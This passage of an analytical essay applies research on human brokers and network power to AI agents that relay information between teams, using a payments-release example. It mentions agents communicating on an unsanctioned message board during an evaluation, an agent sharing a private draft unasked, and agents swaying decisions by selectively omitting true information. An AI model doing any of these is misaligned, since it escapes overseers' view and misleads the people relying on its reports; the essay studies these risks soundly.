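### Can the company simply replace the agent?

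Emerson thinks a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, rather than because pitching matters more. Mechanic also counts being hard to replace as a source of power, as do Hickson and colleagues. An AI agent looks about as easy to replace as any worker could be, since the company can start another copy within minutes, buy a rival product or switch the agent off. According to the theory, then, nobody should depend on the agent much, and it should have almost no power.

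This objection is right about the model but less convincing about everything that has built up around it. After a year, the agent's memory may record that "the Friday thing" means the refund release and that a certain engineer's "should be fine" means trouble. Somebody had to approve each of its connections to the ticket system, the code and people's calendars. People have also changed their habits. The engineers no longer copy support into their messages, because the agent will pass on anything important, and new support staff have never learned whom to call.

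How easily the agent can be replaced also depends on who wants to replace it. The head of IT can order a substitute, but a support worker can't install a rival agent or give it access to the engineers' channels. Her only alternative may be to phone someone she doesn't know. Emerson's point that power belongs to relationships applies here, because an agent that the company can easily replace can still be hard for its readers to do without.

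Replacing the agent doesn't necessarily remove the dependence, either. If a new agent takes over the same channels and posts the same morning summary, support relies on it as it did on the old one. Neither agent could bargain by threatening to withhold its work, as a secretary or an engineer might, but each would choose what support reads. Running two agents side by side would help only if they made different choices, and two copies of the same model might not.

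An agent's accumulated context doesn't make it hard to replace if that context is easy to move. A secretary who retires takes much of what she knows with her, but the threads from which an agent built its memory usually stay in the company's channels, where its successor can read them. If the company can also export the memory and reconnect the tools over a weekend, a year of experience does very little to protect the agent from replacement. Staff may also easily lose the habit of going through the agent, since one long outage could be enough for the support team to learn which engineer to call.

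Even if the reply is correct, the power may belong to the supplier rather than the agent. If the memory is in a format that only the supplier's products can read, leaving would be expensive, and the supplier could use that to raise the price.

A company could test separately whether two teams depend on an agent's model, its memory, or having an agent between them at all. It could change the model and keep the memory, then clear the memory and keep the model, and finally remove the agent for two weeks. If work recovered within a day each time, the objection would stand, and the second premise, that groups come to depend on agents for the information passing between them, would fail for those teams. If only removing the agent caused lasting trouble, the teams would depend on having an agent, but not on a particular one.

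## What studies of human brokers found

If people gain power when others depend on them, employees who stand between separate groups should have more power than colleagues of the same rank. Researchers have been testing this since the 1980s, though not all of them measured power. Some asked who had a reputation for influence, some looked at pay and promotion, and others had judges rate people's ideas. A broker can do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, a manager who hears news from two departments may think of excellent improvements but have no say in whether anyone adopts them.

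### Reputations for influence

In *Being in the Right Place* (1984), Daniel Brass studied 140 employees of a newspaper publisher. None was a supervisor, so formal authority could not explain why some had more influence than others. Brass mapped who passed work to whom, who talked to whom and who were friends, and asked supervisors and other employees whom they considered influential. People in central positions were seen as more influential and were more likely to become supervisors. Kwon and colleagues place Brass among the researchers who attribute a broker's power to control of resources rather than early access to news.

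Surveys like Brass's, which ask people to name influential colleagues, measure reputation, and this can differ from actual influence. People may overlook someone who quietly changes what colleagues decide and credit someone who talks a lot in meetings. Such a survey could easily miss an influential AI agent. For example, the Google employee who called Team Agent a "talkative intern" probably would not have named it as a powerful colleague.

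People may gain influence from knowing a network as well as from their position in it. For *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), David Krackhardt asked the staff of a 36-person firm who they thought went to whom for advice, and who was friends with whom, across the whole company. He compared their answers with what the people involved said about their own ties. Those with a more accurate picture of the advice network had a stronger reputation for power, even after he allowed for their rank and their position in the network. Accuracy about friendships made no difference.

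The result makes sense, because someone who knows whom the finance director consults knows whom to persuade first. But powerful people may also learn more about the network because colleagues confide in them, and a single survey can't show whether the power or the knowledge came first.

### Pay, promotion and good ideas

Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. In a questionnaire, 455 of them named the people they discussed supply-chain matters with and reported how often those people talked to one another. The company supplied salary, evaluation and promotion records for all 673.

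Burt scored each manager's network for constraint, a measure of how far a person's contacts are tied to one another. Someone with five contacts who never talk to each other scores 20. If all five talk to each other, the score is 65, and the maximum is 100. A low score indicates many structural holes, though researchers dispute exactly what the measure captures. Burt gave the maximum score to 193 managers whom no other manager had named, and his results did not change when he treated them separately.

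Brokers earned more, but mainly in senior jobs. Among executives, salaries were about $690 lower for each extra point of constraint, after Burt adjusted for rank, age, education, business unit and location. In the two lowest ranks there was no clear link. The link between constraint and promotion was similar at every rank. After adjustment for age, a manager with a constraint score of 10 had a 68 percent chance of a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28 percent for a manager with a score of 100.

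Burt asked each manager for one change that would improve the supply chain. Two senior managers rated the 455 answers from one to five without knowing who had written them. Ideas from managers with the lowest constraint averaged 2.4, and those from managers with the highest averaged 1.5. Both raters dismissed 14 percent of the ideas in the low-constraint group and 43 percent in the high-constraint group. Burt compares this kind of creativity to an import-export business, because an idea that is ordinary in one group can be valuable in another.

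However, good ideas did not bring much influence. Ten months later, Burt showed the new head of the supply chain a list of 100 ideas that had either scored well or come from senior people. The head knew of only 16 people who had tried to win support for their ideas. Most managers who discussed their idea had done so with colleagues they were already close to, so the ideas tended to stay within the groups where they started. The company was rewarding its brokers but remained just as divided.

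Brokers also have a pay advantage in well-integrated organisations. Burt (2015), in *Reinforced structural holes*, compared supply-chain managers in a divided company with bankers in a much better integrated one and found that people with access to structural holes did better in both. Burt suspects that brokers usually don't need the two groups to work together, because they can learn something in one and use it in the other.

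Brokers' position in the network may not be the main cause of their success. Burt, Kilduff and Tasselli (2013), in *Social Network Analysis*, describe a study of emails in a small firm of headhunters. Brokers there exchanged more varied information and performed better, but headhunters in closed networks who exchanged varied information also performed well. They conclude that the variety of the information predicts performance, and that holes in a network are just a sign that someone has access to varied information. On this account, brokers earn more because of what they know, which is a different advantage from controlling what others know.

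### When experimenters assign the positions

Brass, Krackhardt and Burt studied people in the positions they already held. Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues instead assigned positions in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983). Participants bargained with their neighbours over how to divide points. The valuable deals were between adjacent positions in a chain of five, numbered 1 to 5 here, and each participant could make at most one deal per round.

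Position 3, in the middle of the chain, might look strongest because it has the highest betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other members of a network that run through a given member. It connects four of the six pairs formed by the other four people, while positions 2 and 4 each connect only three.

Emerson's theory of dependence instead predicts that persons 2 and 4 will do best. Person 2 can always deal with person 1, who has no other worthwhile partner. Person 3 therefore has to offer person 2 a better deal than person 1 does, or try person 4, who can turn to person 5 in the same way. Persons 2 and 4 did do best in the experiment. Talent and ambition can't explain the result, because the experimenters decided who sat where.

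This is the strongest evidence that a position can itself cause power, but the exchange it involved differs from passing on news. Person 2 could make a deal with only one partner per round, so the people at 1 and 3 had to compete. The payments agent, however, can send the support team a summary and still send the engineers a list of complaints, so neither team has to outbid the other. Kwon and colleagues also point out that playing two parties off against each other works only if both offer the broker the same thing.

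The competition would be closer to the experiment if an agent were handing out something scarce, such as an engineer's one free hour, though the agent would still be dividing up other people's time rather than bargaining for itself. Two of the experiment's findings do apply to the payments case. People with no one else to deal with did badly, and the member on the most paths was not the most powerful.

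### Brokers who seem impartial

Gould and Fernandez later tested whether their five broker roles bring influence in national politics. *A Dilemma of State Power* (Fernandez and Gould, 1994) uses a survey of organisations involved in US health policy, such as federal agencies, professional associations and other interest groups. The survey recorded which organisations communicated with each other about health policy and which they considered especially influential. Fernandez and Gould used the answers to count how often each organisation filled each role.

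Organisations that did more brokering generally had stronger reputations for influence. But government bodies in the liaison and consultant roles, where the broker belongs to neither party's group, gained influence only if they refrained from taking public positions on policy. The dilemma in the title is that an agency can become influential by standing between outside interests, but may lose that influence if it openly pushes a policy of its own.

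Perhaps a hospital association will share information with an agency, and believe what the agency passes on, as long as it doesn't suspect the agency of taking sides. The survey can't confirm this, because it measured reputation, and agencies that kept quiet may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have been getting what they wanted without speaking up. Kwon and colleagues do report similar findings from other settings, where brokers lost power if they seemed to pursue their own interests and damaged their reputations if they failed to stay impartial.

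Many employees would probably see an agent installed by the IT department as neutral, since it has no budget to defend and no rival to outdo. If the health-policy finding applies, that impression should make the agent's position as a broker more valuable. The federal agencies had to avoid taking sides to keep their influence, which limited how they could use it, but an AI agent can favour one side and still appear impartial. For example, leaving out an engineer's doubts about Friday's release helps the people who want to release on Friday, but it doesn't look like taking a side.

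The same finding suggests how an agent might lose influence. If the payments agent began recommending release dates, or if support staff learned that the head of payments had written its instructions, they might start to discount what it told them. That could be healthy, because it would give them a reason to ask an engineer. Apparent neutrality is unlikely to matter for every agent, though. The condition applied to government bodies, which people expect to be even-handed, whereas an agent that everyone knows argues for the sales team is more like a lobby group.

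### The Medici

A famous case of brokerage comes from fifteenth-century Florence. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) asked how the banker Cosimo de' Medici came to dominate the city while seldom holding public office. They identified 215 families in the political elite. For 92 of these, they had data on marriages, business partnerships, loans, friendships and other ties, mostly from a book by the historian Dale Kent.

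Network ties distinguished the Medici's supporters from their opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, much better than wealth or newness to politics did. Of the families that had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, 93 percent joined the Medici party. Of the other families that took a side, 82 percent joined the oligarchs. The two sides were about equally rich. Old families supported the Medici as well as new ones, although people at the time saw the Medici as champions of families new to politics.

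The Medici's supporters also had little to do with one another. The family married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families, many of them neighbours. The old families looked down on the new ones and rarely met them, so the Medici could rely on snobbery to keep the two groups apart. The oligarchs, by contrast, had intermarried heavily. When their leader called for troops in the final confrontation, several families had a plausible claim to lead, and some supporters drifted away while the oligarchs consulted each other. The Medici party mobilised at once, although Cosimo was in exile in Venice and could send only secret instructions.

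Padgett and Ansell argue that the party formed around Cosimo without his planning it, and that he realised what his network could do only later, during a war with Milan. Even in power, he seemed mostly to respond to requests. He would typically end a meeting with a promise no firmer than "Yes my son, I shall look into that", and people tried to guess what he wanted and do it.

This single case shows that it is possible for a family to gain control from a position between separated groups without having designed that position. It can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't include families elsewhere that had similar positions and didn't gain control. It also can't fully separate the effect of the position from that of the family's other advantages, which included a large international bank.

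The data also leave room for doubt about cause. Elite families arranged marriages partly as political alliances, so some ties may have followed loyalties instead of creating them. Kent identified the Medici's supporters mainly from letters to and from the family, which may favour families with close ties to the Medici. Neutral families also make up a smaller share of Padgett and Ansell's 92 families than of the elite as a whole.

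Once Cosimo understood his network, he used it to take over the government, so the case is better evidence that a position can arise unplanned than that it can have large effects without anyone deciding to use it. The payments agent's position also arose unplanned, but so far nobody is using it for anything similar.

### Does the position cause the success?

Burt found a correlation between networks and success, but he writes that the link "cannot be causal", because networks only provide a setting in which people can act. A manager has to use the contacts, for example by carrying a good practice from one division to another.

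Ability may also lead people into broker positions. A talented engineer who gets calls from every department will have contacts across the company and probably a high salary, and her talent may explain both. Success can bring contacts too, because senior jobs put people in touch with more of the company. Burt's directors and vice-presidents had an average constraint score of about 30, compared with 74 for the lowest rank of managers.

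Burt could partly account for ability because the company had graded 114 of the managers on a leadership course. Those whose networks spanned structural holes had earned better grades, as one would expect if able people become brokers. But when he considered grades and networks together, only networks helped to predict how the judges rated managers' ideas. This counts against ability as the whole explanation, although a course grade captures only part of what makes someone good at a job.

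According to Kwon and colleagues, people who adjust their behaviour to suit each situation are more likely to become brokers, but a meta-analysis found that personality had a fairly small effect overall. Burt compared managers' networks with their promotions in the following year, which gives some evidence that the networks came first. However, a manager whom the company has already chosen for promotion may build wide contacts before receiving the new title.

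An AI agent becomes a broker when an administrator adds it to two channels, so it doesn't need the talent or charm that human brokers may rely on. This removes one kind of selection, but companies will probably introduce another by putting agents where communication matters most or is already going badly. If a support team makes more mistakes after the agent arrives, the cause may be the trouble that led the company to install it. A company could avoid this problem by choosing at random which teams get an agent first.

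### Advantages that fade

Broker positions become less valuable when other people bridge the same gap. In *Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (2008), Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt modelled people who add and drop ties to lower their own constraint. In most of the resulting stable networks, people were split into two sets, and each person had ties to everyone in the other set and no one in their own. With two sets of three, for example, each person would have three contacts who don't talk to one another. Everyone would be a broker, but no one would be essential, because any two people in the same set could reach each other through any of the three people in the other.

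In the model, everyone tries to fill structural holes, but real employees often don't. Burt's managers had been with their company for 18 years on average. The company rewarded brokers, yet only 3 percent of the ties among its 89 most senior supply-chain people directly joined different business units. Burt quotes a manager who didn't want his staff even thinking about alternatives, because it put them behind schedule. A gap can evidently stay open for years even when people would gain by closing it.

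Bridges between groups also tend to disappear. In *Bridge Decay* (2002), Burt followed the networks of bankers in one organisation for four years and found that about nine in ten bridges were gone within a year. In *Stabilizing brokerage* (2011), Stovel, Golub and Meyersson Milgrom describe brokerage as fragile because, in Kwon and colleagues' summary, many bridges are weak ties that easily lapse, brokers feel pulled in two directions, and people lose confidence in someone who could profit from knowing more than they do. But people who lose bridges often build new ones. Kwon and colleagues report that having been a broker is the best predictor of being one now, so a person can remain a broker while their ties change.

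Brokers may also gain less where people value loyalty to the group. Zhixing Xiao and Anne Tsui's *When Brokers May Not Work* (2007) used data from four Chinese high-tech companies and measured career success, not power. Employees whose networks spanned structural holes tended to do worse, especially in companies that demanded strong mutual commitment. In those companies, people who brought their colleagues together did better. But Kwon and colleagues report that brokers had the usual advantage in an earlier study of French managers and a later one of Chinese managers. So Chinese culture in general can't explain Xiao and Tsui's result, and company culture may matter more.

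### What carries over to AI agents

The findings most likely to apply to software are those that depend on how people around the broker behave. In the exchange experiment, people without a good alternative had to accept worse terms. Support staff who can't easily reach an engineer will likewise make do with a poor summary, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. The value of seeming impartial probably carries over too, because it depends on what others believe about the broker, but people may judge software's impartiality differently from a federal agency's.

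AI agents would share part of the advantage that human brokers get from access to varied information. An agent that reads ten teams' channels gets more varied news than almost any employee, without having to maintain relationships in each team. Whether this would give it better ideas depends on the model and on whether anyone asks it for ideas. The managers Burt studied had to notice that a routine solution in one group would help another, and an agent whose only task is to summarise might never look for such a connection.

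Krackhardt's finding is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent could count who replies to whom in every channel it reads and perhaps map the advice network better than most employees could, though it would miss conversations over lunch. But knowing the network gives someone power only if they use that knowledge to choose allies or time a request. An agent that writes summaries has no reason to do this, but one instructed to get a proposal approved by Friday might, since finding out whose opinion the decision-maker trusts would help it finish the task.

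The results on pay and promotion depend on human careers, which software doesn't have. The nearest equivalent to a promotion may be a company adding an agent to twenty more channels because it likes the agent's work in two. The agent's reach would grow much as a promoted manager's does, but it would also have new permissions, which an ordinary access check would detect. These studies therefore offer little support for the idea that an agent would gain a stronger position without new permissions.

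Some of the limits on human brokers may not apply to AI agents. A banker changes projects and stops calling an old contact, but an agent stays connected to a channel until somebody disconnects it. Employees may resent a colleague who gets ahead by acting as their go-between, but they have less reason to envy software. Competition could still reduce an agent's importance if two suppliers' agents carried news between the same teams and selected different information to pass on.

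Kwon and colleagues found that studies usually treat brokering as deliberate, and they list brokering without intention or awareness as a question for future work. There is therefore little evidence from human brokers about cases like the payments agent, which leaves out information unintentionally.

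## How agents come to stand between teams, and whether they stay there

Most AI at work cannot broker information between people, because it serves one person at a time. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, calls AI a "single-player technology" and says that a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI just has 10,000 private accounts. On a network map, each of those AIs would have one tie, to its user, so no path between two employees would run through it. Mollick relies on conversations with executives and experience with Claude Tag, not on a count of what companies have installed. But if this impression is right, the first premise, that agents come to stand between groups with few other links, so far applies to only a small part of workplace AI.

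An agent can come to stand between teams in at least four ways. A manager can put it there, people can go to it because asking it is easier than asking a colleague, it can speak up without being asked, or other agents can choose to contact it.

### Put there by a manager

Google's Team Agent posted more than 11,000 responses over five months in more than 20 teams. Before it joined a team, every member signed a consent form, and an administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists it could read by default. It had its own account, so people could share a file with it as they would with a colleague. But each team had its own instance with its own memory, so most instances were not in a position to pass information between teams.

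The exceptions were the teams that connected one instance to several chat spaces. In the payments case, this would mean adding the support channel to an agent that already works for the engineers. The change might take a few seconds and look like a minor convenience, but it would do more to make the agent a broker than a year of summarising for the engineers alone. An access check would show the new connection, but not how much people on both sides came to rely on it.

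Users worried about what an agent with shared memory might repeat, but some also wanted it to know more. One person interviewed by Qadri and colleagues, who discussed early or sensitive ideas in a leaders-only chat, wanted an agent to know everything said there and use "discretion" about what to repeat elsewhere. Another compared such an agent to a good program manager, in whom people confide things they would not tell the whole team. Google's developers had kept the agent from drawing on one-to-one conversations in group chats, and some users found this made it less helpful.

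These users were asking for a broker, because an agent that judges what each group should hear has the control that Burt describes. A fixed rule that blocks all private information would leave the agent little to decide. The judgment is hard even for people. One interviewee said that engineers sometimes could not tell what to share widely and what to keep within the team. So employees who just want a more useful assistant may create the demand for agents with more discretion, without anyone intending to give those agents influence.

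Some users placed Team Agent near the bottom of the hierarchy, as in the "talkative intern" and "failing apprentice" descriptions above. One team treated it like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat. Another user compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Mollick's team had a similar experience with Claude Tag, which took orders from everyone, started threads and produced a lot of material. Nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a peer or a coordinator.

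Low rank doesn't rule out influence, as Mechanic's example of secretaries shows, but an agent with an unclear job will probably have less of it. People can't depend on an agent for news from another team unless they expect it to bring that news. A manager can create that expectation by telling the agent to report every decision the payments team makes to the support team. This puts the agent in a stronger position as a broker between the teams than if the manager had installed it as a general helper and let people work out what it was for.

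### Easier to ask than a colleague

An engineer may take hours to answer a question from support, and may be short-tempered about it, but the agent replies in seconds. Support staff could therefore make the agent the usual route between the teams through many small choices, even if no manager decided that it should be.

People ask colleagues for help partly to draw on their skills, which AI can increasingly supply. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product innovation problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Someone who wants help thinking through a new product may therefore need a partner less, but the experiment can't show that people would stop seeking one, because participants didn't choose whether to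 work alone.

Other questions have answers that only particular people know. For example, a support worker can't use skill alone to work out whether the engineers fixed the refund bug last night. An agent can answer only if it has read what the engineers wrote, and then it is passing information between the teams. When AI replaces a colleague's skill or relays a colleague's news, two people lose a reason to talk, but the AI becomes a broker between them only when it relays news.

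Poor answers should limit how much people rely on the agent. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and one user complained that it cited old or speculative notes "like it's the law of the land". Another felt they had to watch everything it did. But these users were working with the agent in their own team, so they were well placed to recognise an abandoned plan. Support staff reading about the engineers' plans would be much less likely to spot the same mistake. Errors may therefore discourage the people who need the agent least, while people in other teams go on trusting it.

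### Speaking up unasked

A Google employee had saved a draft of a poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the employee replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the draft, which the employee had not wanted anyone to see yet.

The agent already had access to the folder, so it needed no new permission. The draft had stayed private out of ordinary courtesy, which let its owner choose when to show it. The agent made that choice itself, and so exercised a broker's control simply by being too helpful. The mistake was small, but an agent connected to two teams could share a half-finished release plan in the same way.

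An agent's unprompted suggestions sometimes leave people to deal with each other directly. Team Agent once encouraged two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to continue in a side thread, and it suggested turning another long exchange into a meeting. In Obstfeld's terms, it was acting as a brief iungens, who brings people together and then drops out. One user complained that the agent offered to arrange meetings for people who were happy debating in the chat, and another pointed out that colleagues then had to turn down a meeting neither had asked for.

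Mollick describes a different habit that would keep an agent from becoming much of a broker. When AI agents need something, they tend to go back to whoever started the task, even if someone else is the right person to ask. Suppose a support worker asks the payments agent to find out why a refund failed. If the agent takes its questions about the code back to the support worker instead of the payments team, it carries no information between the two teams, even though it has ties to both.

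An agent that speaks up too often can also drive people away. One user felt that Google had "thrust" Team Agent on the team and said, "It's the person who speaks the most who is least invited." Another compared it to "big brother". Users could add a tag to stop it from reading a message, document or bug, and could remove it from a chat. Besides the side channels for talk about hiring, at least one user moved to a private chat just to keep a sense of autonomy.

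This kind of retreat weakens the agent's position with those who join the private channel, because they now exchange information without it, but it could strengthen the agent's position with everyone else. If three engineers move their doubts about Friday's release into a private chat, the agent's morning summary for support will omit those doubts, even if the agent faithfully reports everything it can read. Support staff cannot tell that the conversation has moved, so they may trust the summary as much as before.

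The interviews can't show how common these reactions were, because the researchers deliberately chose some people with positive opinions and some with negative ones. They interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, four of whom had used the agent for only a week. The interviewers worked for Google but hadn't helped build Team Agent, and its developers saw only anonymised quotations and the final findings, which probably made it easier for people to complain.

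### Chosen by other agents

A company that uses many agents may let each one choose which others to consult. Some agents may then become central without anyone planning it.

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested this with 100 language-model agents. In one task, each agent held part of the evidence needed to answer a question. In another, agents debated and could revise their answers. A program called the administrator repeatedly proposed connections between agents. Each time, one agent wrote a message to another, and the receiver decided how much to communicate, measured by the length of the exchange, the number of further rounds and the reasoning effort.

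The kinds of agent that were already prominent attracted a growing share of new communication, a pattern called preferential attachment. These were usually the larger or newer models, but weaker models sometimes became central when the instructions gave agents different roles. An agent can therefore become a hub, a member with unusually many ties, because of its assigned role rather than its ability. Strengthening the preference for prominent agents made the group more accurate when the stronger models were central and less accurate when the weaker ones were.

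The experiment's rules produced part of this pattern. The administrator proposed prominent kinds of agent more often. Suppose there are two kinds, R and B. In simplified form, the probability that the next agent proposed as a receiver is of kind R is

$$\pi_R = \frac{D_R + N_R\,\delta}{D + N\,\delta}$$

Here $D_R$ is the amount of communication R agents have received so far, and $D$ is the total for all agents. $N_R$ and $N$ are the numbers of R agents and of all agents, and δ is a constant that gives less prominent agents a chance too. If R agents make up five of ten agents and have received 80 of 100 units of communication, and δ is 2, the probability is 90 divided by 120, or 75 percent, even though they are only half the group.

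Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the hierarchy results from both this unequal visibility and the agents' own decisions. Something similar could easily happen in a company, for example if a directory listed the most popular agents first. The experiment is good evidence that small early advantages can grow when software displays them, but weaker evidence that agents would prefer already popular agents without such a display.

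The administrator also picked a kind of agent first and then chose at random among the agents of that kind, so no agent had a built-in advantage over others of its kind. In a company, this would be like all agents preferring to consult copies of the same model.

### Bridges on an agents' forum

Researchers have studied agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 days of activity by 15,083 accounts in 759 topic communities. Of the accounts that commented on posts, 63 percent commented in only one community, while one account commented in 250.

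Price and colleagues also mapped which accounts posted in the same communities and calculated each account's betweenness. The highest score was about twice the second-highest and more than five times the third. Only four accounts were in the top ten for both betweenness and number of ties, so the accounts with the most ties were often not the ones that linked different parts of the forum.

Price and colleagues, citing Burt, say that the bridging accounts occupy structural holes. The shape of the network fits that description, but the accounts probably did little brokering. An account could comment in 250 communities without carrying anything from one to another and still produce a similar network. Only about 1 percent of the links between commenters and the accounts they commented on ran in both directions.

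That figure could be too low, because Price and colleagues had no data on replies to comments, where conversations might have continued. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) included replies in a separate analysis of the forum, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, and also found few mutual ties and a sparse network with prominent hubs. The missing replies therefore probably don't explain the result.

The groups also had plenty of other links between them. Price and colleagues used an algorithm to sort accounts into groups according to who commented on whom, and about 70 percent of the links still ran between groups. Accounts also had little time to come to depend on one another, since for half of them the first and last recorded actions were less than two and a half minutes apart. Because Moltbook didn't reliably check who was behind an account, some of the "agents" may have been people.

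Agents sometimes open communication channels that nobody assigned to them. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated with one another on an unsanctioned message board. A company that maps only the channels it has approved could miss channels like this.

### Do people stop talking to each other?

The fourth premise is that the agent's position strengthens as other links lapse. The best evidence against it comes from an experiment at a European technology services firm, reported in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. Of 316 employees in 42 teams, some were chosen at random to receive an AI assistant customised with the firm's own knowledge, and the rest worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had become more central in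 the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks, with more connections and more frequent exchanges of knowledge.

This is a strong result because the assistant had information about the firm, so employees could have taken their questions to it rather than to expert colleagues. Instead, specialists became more central in the knowledge network, and by more than generalists did. The researchers had expected AI to free up time for collaboration and to make its users more valuable as sources of knowledge. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the result arose because sociable employees chose to use AI.

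Still, extra connections among people who already talk every day do little to close a structural hole. A payments engineer who consulted three more engineers would become more central in the network without being any closer to the support team. Three months is also short compared with how long a friendship between departments takes to fade.

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), by Nia Nixon and colleagues, reports evidence to the contrary. Eighty students at the University of California, Irvine, discussed in groups of three, by text chat, whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups consisted only of students, while the other 16 had two students and an AI with the persona of a fellow student.

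*The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the AI talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its groups, although its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in those groups responded less to what others had said, averaging 0.065 on the researchers' measure of responsiveness, about a third below the 0.098 in all-student groups. Others also took up their ideas less. These students felt that voice and influence were less equally shared and reported a weaker sense of belonging, though the difference in belonging was only borderline statistically significant.

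Groups with an AI also had one fewer student, which makes these results harder to interpret. Each student in a mixed group had only one other person to respond to, instead of two. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but they could not remove it. Each student in the mixed groups also contributed less, which is hard to explain by group size alone, since one might expect each person to talk more in a smaller group.

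Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the experiment tested only one small model, with a fixed personality, in groups of strangers who talked for 18 minutes. Colleagues who have worked together for years may be harder to distract. Students felt less valued in groups where the AI talked more, but the researchers didn't vary how much it talked, so it's unclear whether a quieter AI would have helped.

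The timing matters most for the fourth premise. Nixon and colleagues looked for signs that the gap between the two kinds of group widened during the discussion and found none; responsiveness was lower from the start. If an agent caused links between people to lapse gradually, the effect should grow over weeks or months, and an 18-minute conversation is too short to show whether it does.

### A personal assistant and a shared intermediary

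The two experiments can both be right because they measured different things. A person can gain contacts over three months while paying less attention to each of them in any one conversation. The AI's role also differed, since the INSEAD assistant helped individual employees with their own work, while Nixon's AI took part in a shared conversation.

Suppose a payments engineer has a personal AI assistant that helps her finish the refund fix by noon. Support still doesn't know about it, so she has a reason to call them and the time to do it. If the two teams share an agent that reads that the fix is finished and tells support, it takes over the communication that her assistant left to her. An engineer who uses both could gain contacts with her assistant's help, while the shared agent removes her need for them.

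Nixon's experiment is only a partial guide to the shared agent, because the two students could read each other's messages throughout. The AI competed for their attention but didn't carry messages between them. The effect might be worse in the payments case, where people can't see what the agent leaves out. Or it might be milder, because support and the engineers usually give each other little attention and so have less of it to lose.

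Personal assistants may sometimes do harm too, by weakening relationships between teammates. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries. Turning to AI instead of a teammate was associated with at least 20 percent lower trust and coordination. The researchers suggest that people who see AI as the better source give up conversations that would have built trust. But someone who already distrusts a colleague has a good reason to ask AI instead, and a survey can't easily show which came first. At a conference covered in *AI can make everyone work faster. What happens to the team?* (Brouwers, 2026), Josette Gevers similarly worried that people who consult an AI on their own may talk less with teammates about how their work fits together.

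*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments, which avoid that problem of cause and effect. Exposure to AI changed how people dealt with one another, including the language they shared, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were. The effects appeared with AI of different quality and in different tasks, and the researchers suspect that mere exposure is enough to cause them. If so, whether an AI is personal or shared may matter less than the payments example suggests. But a change in the words colleagues use with each other does not mean that they have stopped talking to each other.

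On balance, the INSEAD result is a good reason to reject the claim that people who use AI stop talking to their colleagues. It doesn't settle the narrower claim about shared agents, because none of these studies placed an agent between two groups and then counted how often people in one group contacted people in the other directly.

Mollick's essay suggests another way for teams to lose contact with each other. Executives told Mollick about teams of two or three people who use AI to do work that once took dozens, often work that belongs to legal, marketing or sales. A product team that drafts its own contracts has less reason to call a lawyer. This opens a structural hole between the teams, but no broker fills it because each person is using a private AI. If the company later installs a shared agent, there may be wider gaps for it to bridge than there were a few years earlier.

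### Ties that nobody replaces

A shared agent could weaken direct ties between groups without harming any existing relationship, just by making new contacts seem unnecessary. People change jobs and finish projects, so groups stay connected only if someone keeps making new contacts. In Burt's study of bankers, most relationships that connected separate groups ended within a year, long before workplace AI agents existed.

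Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $B_t$ be the number of direct ties between two departments in year $t$, and suppose that one in ten survives to the next year while people form $r$ new ones:

$$B_{t+1} = 0.1\,B_t + r$$

If one in ten ties survives each year, people with ten ties need to make nine new ones a year to keep the total at ten. If an agent answers the questions that used to lead to introductions, and people make only half as many new ties, or 4.5 a year, the expected total drops to 5.5 after one year and eventually settles at 5. This can happen without anyone quarrelling or deliberately stopping contact. The one-in-ten figure comes from a single organisation of bankers, and the same decline would take longer to appear where ties last longer.

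The agent's position would strengthen as this happened, because more of the remaining paths would run through it. Replacing the agent would not by itself restore the missing ties. The turnover also makes it easy to blame an agent unfairly. A company that counts contacts only among pairs who already knew each other will see a steep fall after installing an agent, but it would have seen one without the agent too. It needs to count new contacts as well, and compare them with those in departments that have no shared agent.

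New ties could also increase. Google's developers designed Team Agent partly to strengthen connections between people within teams, and an organisation could give an agent the same aim between departments. If the agent replied to support's questions with the name of the engineer who knew the answer, and this raised new ties from 9 to 12 a year, the number of direct ties would settle at about 13 and the departments would need the agent less.

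## How passing on information changes decisions

The third premise is that what agents pass on changes decisions. An agent could change a decision by lying, but it can also do so without writing anything false.

Suppose the payments engineers test Friday's release on Wednesday. Nine of ten tests pass, but in the tenth, the software charges a customer twice. Priya, who wrote the refund code, posts that the release "should be fine unless someone pays with two cards", but that she would rather wait a week. The support manager must decide by noon on Thursday whether to email customers that refunds will work from Friday.

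### Seven ways to vary a true message

The most obvious choice is selection. The agent's morning summary could mention the nine tests that passed and leave out the tenth.

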